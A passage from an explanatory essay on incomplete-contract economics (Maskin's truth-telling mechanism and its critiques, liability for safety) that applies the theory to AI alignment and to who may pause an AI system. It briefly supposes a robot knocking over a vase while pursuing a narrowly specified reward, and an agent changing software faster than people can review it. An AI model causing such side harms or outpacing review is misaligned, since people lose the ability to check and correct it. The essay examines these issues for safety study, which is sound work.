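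4. If he leaves it, the challenge has failed and the seller pays a fine of £100.

The seller makes money by challenging a lie and loses £50 by challenging the truth. The buyer can work this out in advance, so he tells the truth, and the contract doesn't have to describe the product.

Other economists have found weaknesses in this scheme. The seller's £100 has to go to an outsider, because if it went to the buyer, he could profit by refusing the product even after a lie. But just before she pays, the two would do better to keep the money and share it. Maskin's solution is a random penalty. The seller is equally likely to pay the buyer a large sum or to receive the same sum from him. A seller who dislikes risk will want to avoid this, but the buyer gains nothing on average.

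*Subgame-perfect implementation under information perturbations* (Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2012) raises a more serious objection. It finds that the kind of mechanism on which Maskin's is based no longer produces even approximately truthful announcements if the parties are very slightly unsure of the facts or of what the other side knows. Real companies are usually much less certain than that.

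Maskin concedes that it may be "too much to expect" that people can forecast their gains and losses. Maskin and Tirole don't propose that anyone use such contracts. They conclude that if contracts leave things out because people cannot foresee events, economists need a better theory of limited reasoning to explain the omissions.

For safety, it is useful to make somebody responsible for an outcome instead of a list of causes. A government could require a water company to pay a fixed sum to everyone its water makes ill, whatever the cause. The company would then have a motive to look for causes that no official had thought of. But to decide how much to spend on prevention, it would need to know how likely unidentified causes are to make people ill, which hazard analysis can't estimate. Payment also couldn't compensate those who died, and if the damages exceeded the company's assets, it would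 go bankrupt and the victims would go unpaid.

### Instructions to an AI as an incomplete contract

The computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield applied this theory to AI in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (first released in 2018). They compare the goal that developers give an AI system to an incomplete contract. A robot rewarded only for carrying boxes across a room may knock over a vase in its way. A person with equally brief instructions would walk around the vase, because law and custom supply terms that nobody wrote into the contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on AI systems that could fill gaps in the same way.

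If this worked, developers would not need to list every vase, but they would depend on the AI learning the right customs and following them. Custom may not settle what to do when people disagree, as Rittel and Webber think they usually do in matters of policy. There may also be no custom for new situations, such as an AI agent that changes a company's software faster than anyone can read it.

Somebody then needs the authority to decide. Carlucci and colleagues found that AI developers do not state in their published safety rules who can pause or restrict the AI. In Grossman and Hart's terms, the developers leave unclear who holds the residual rights. Before finishing the list of hazards, a developer could name the person who may stop the system.
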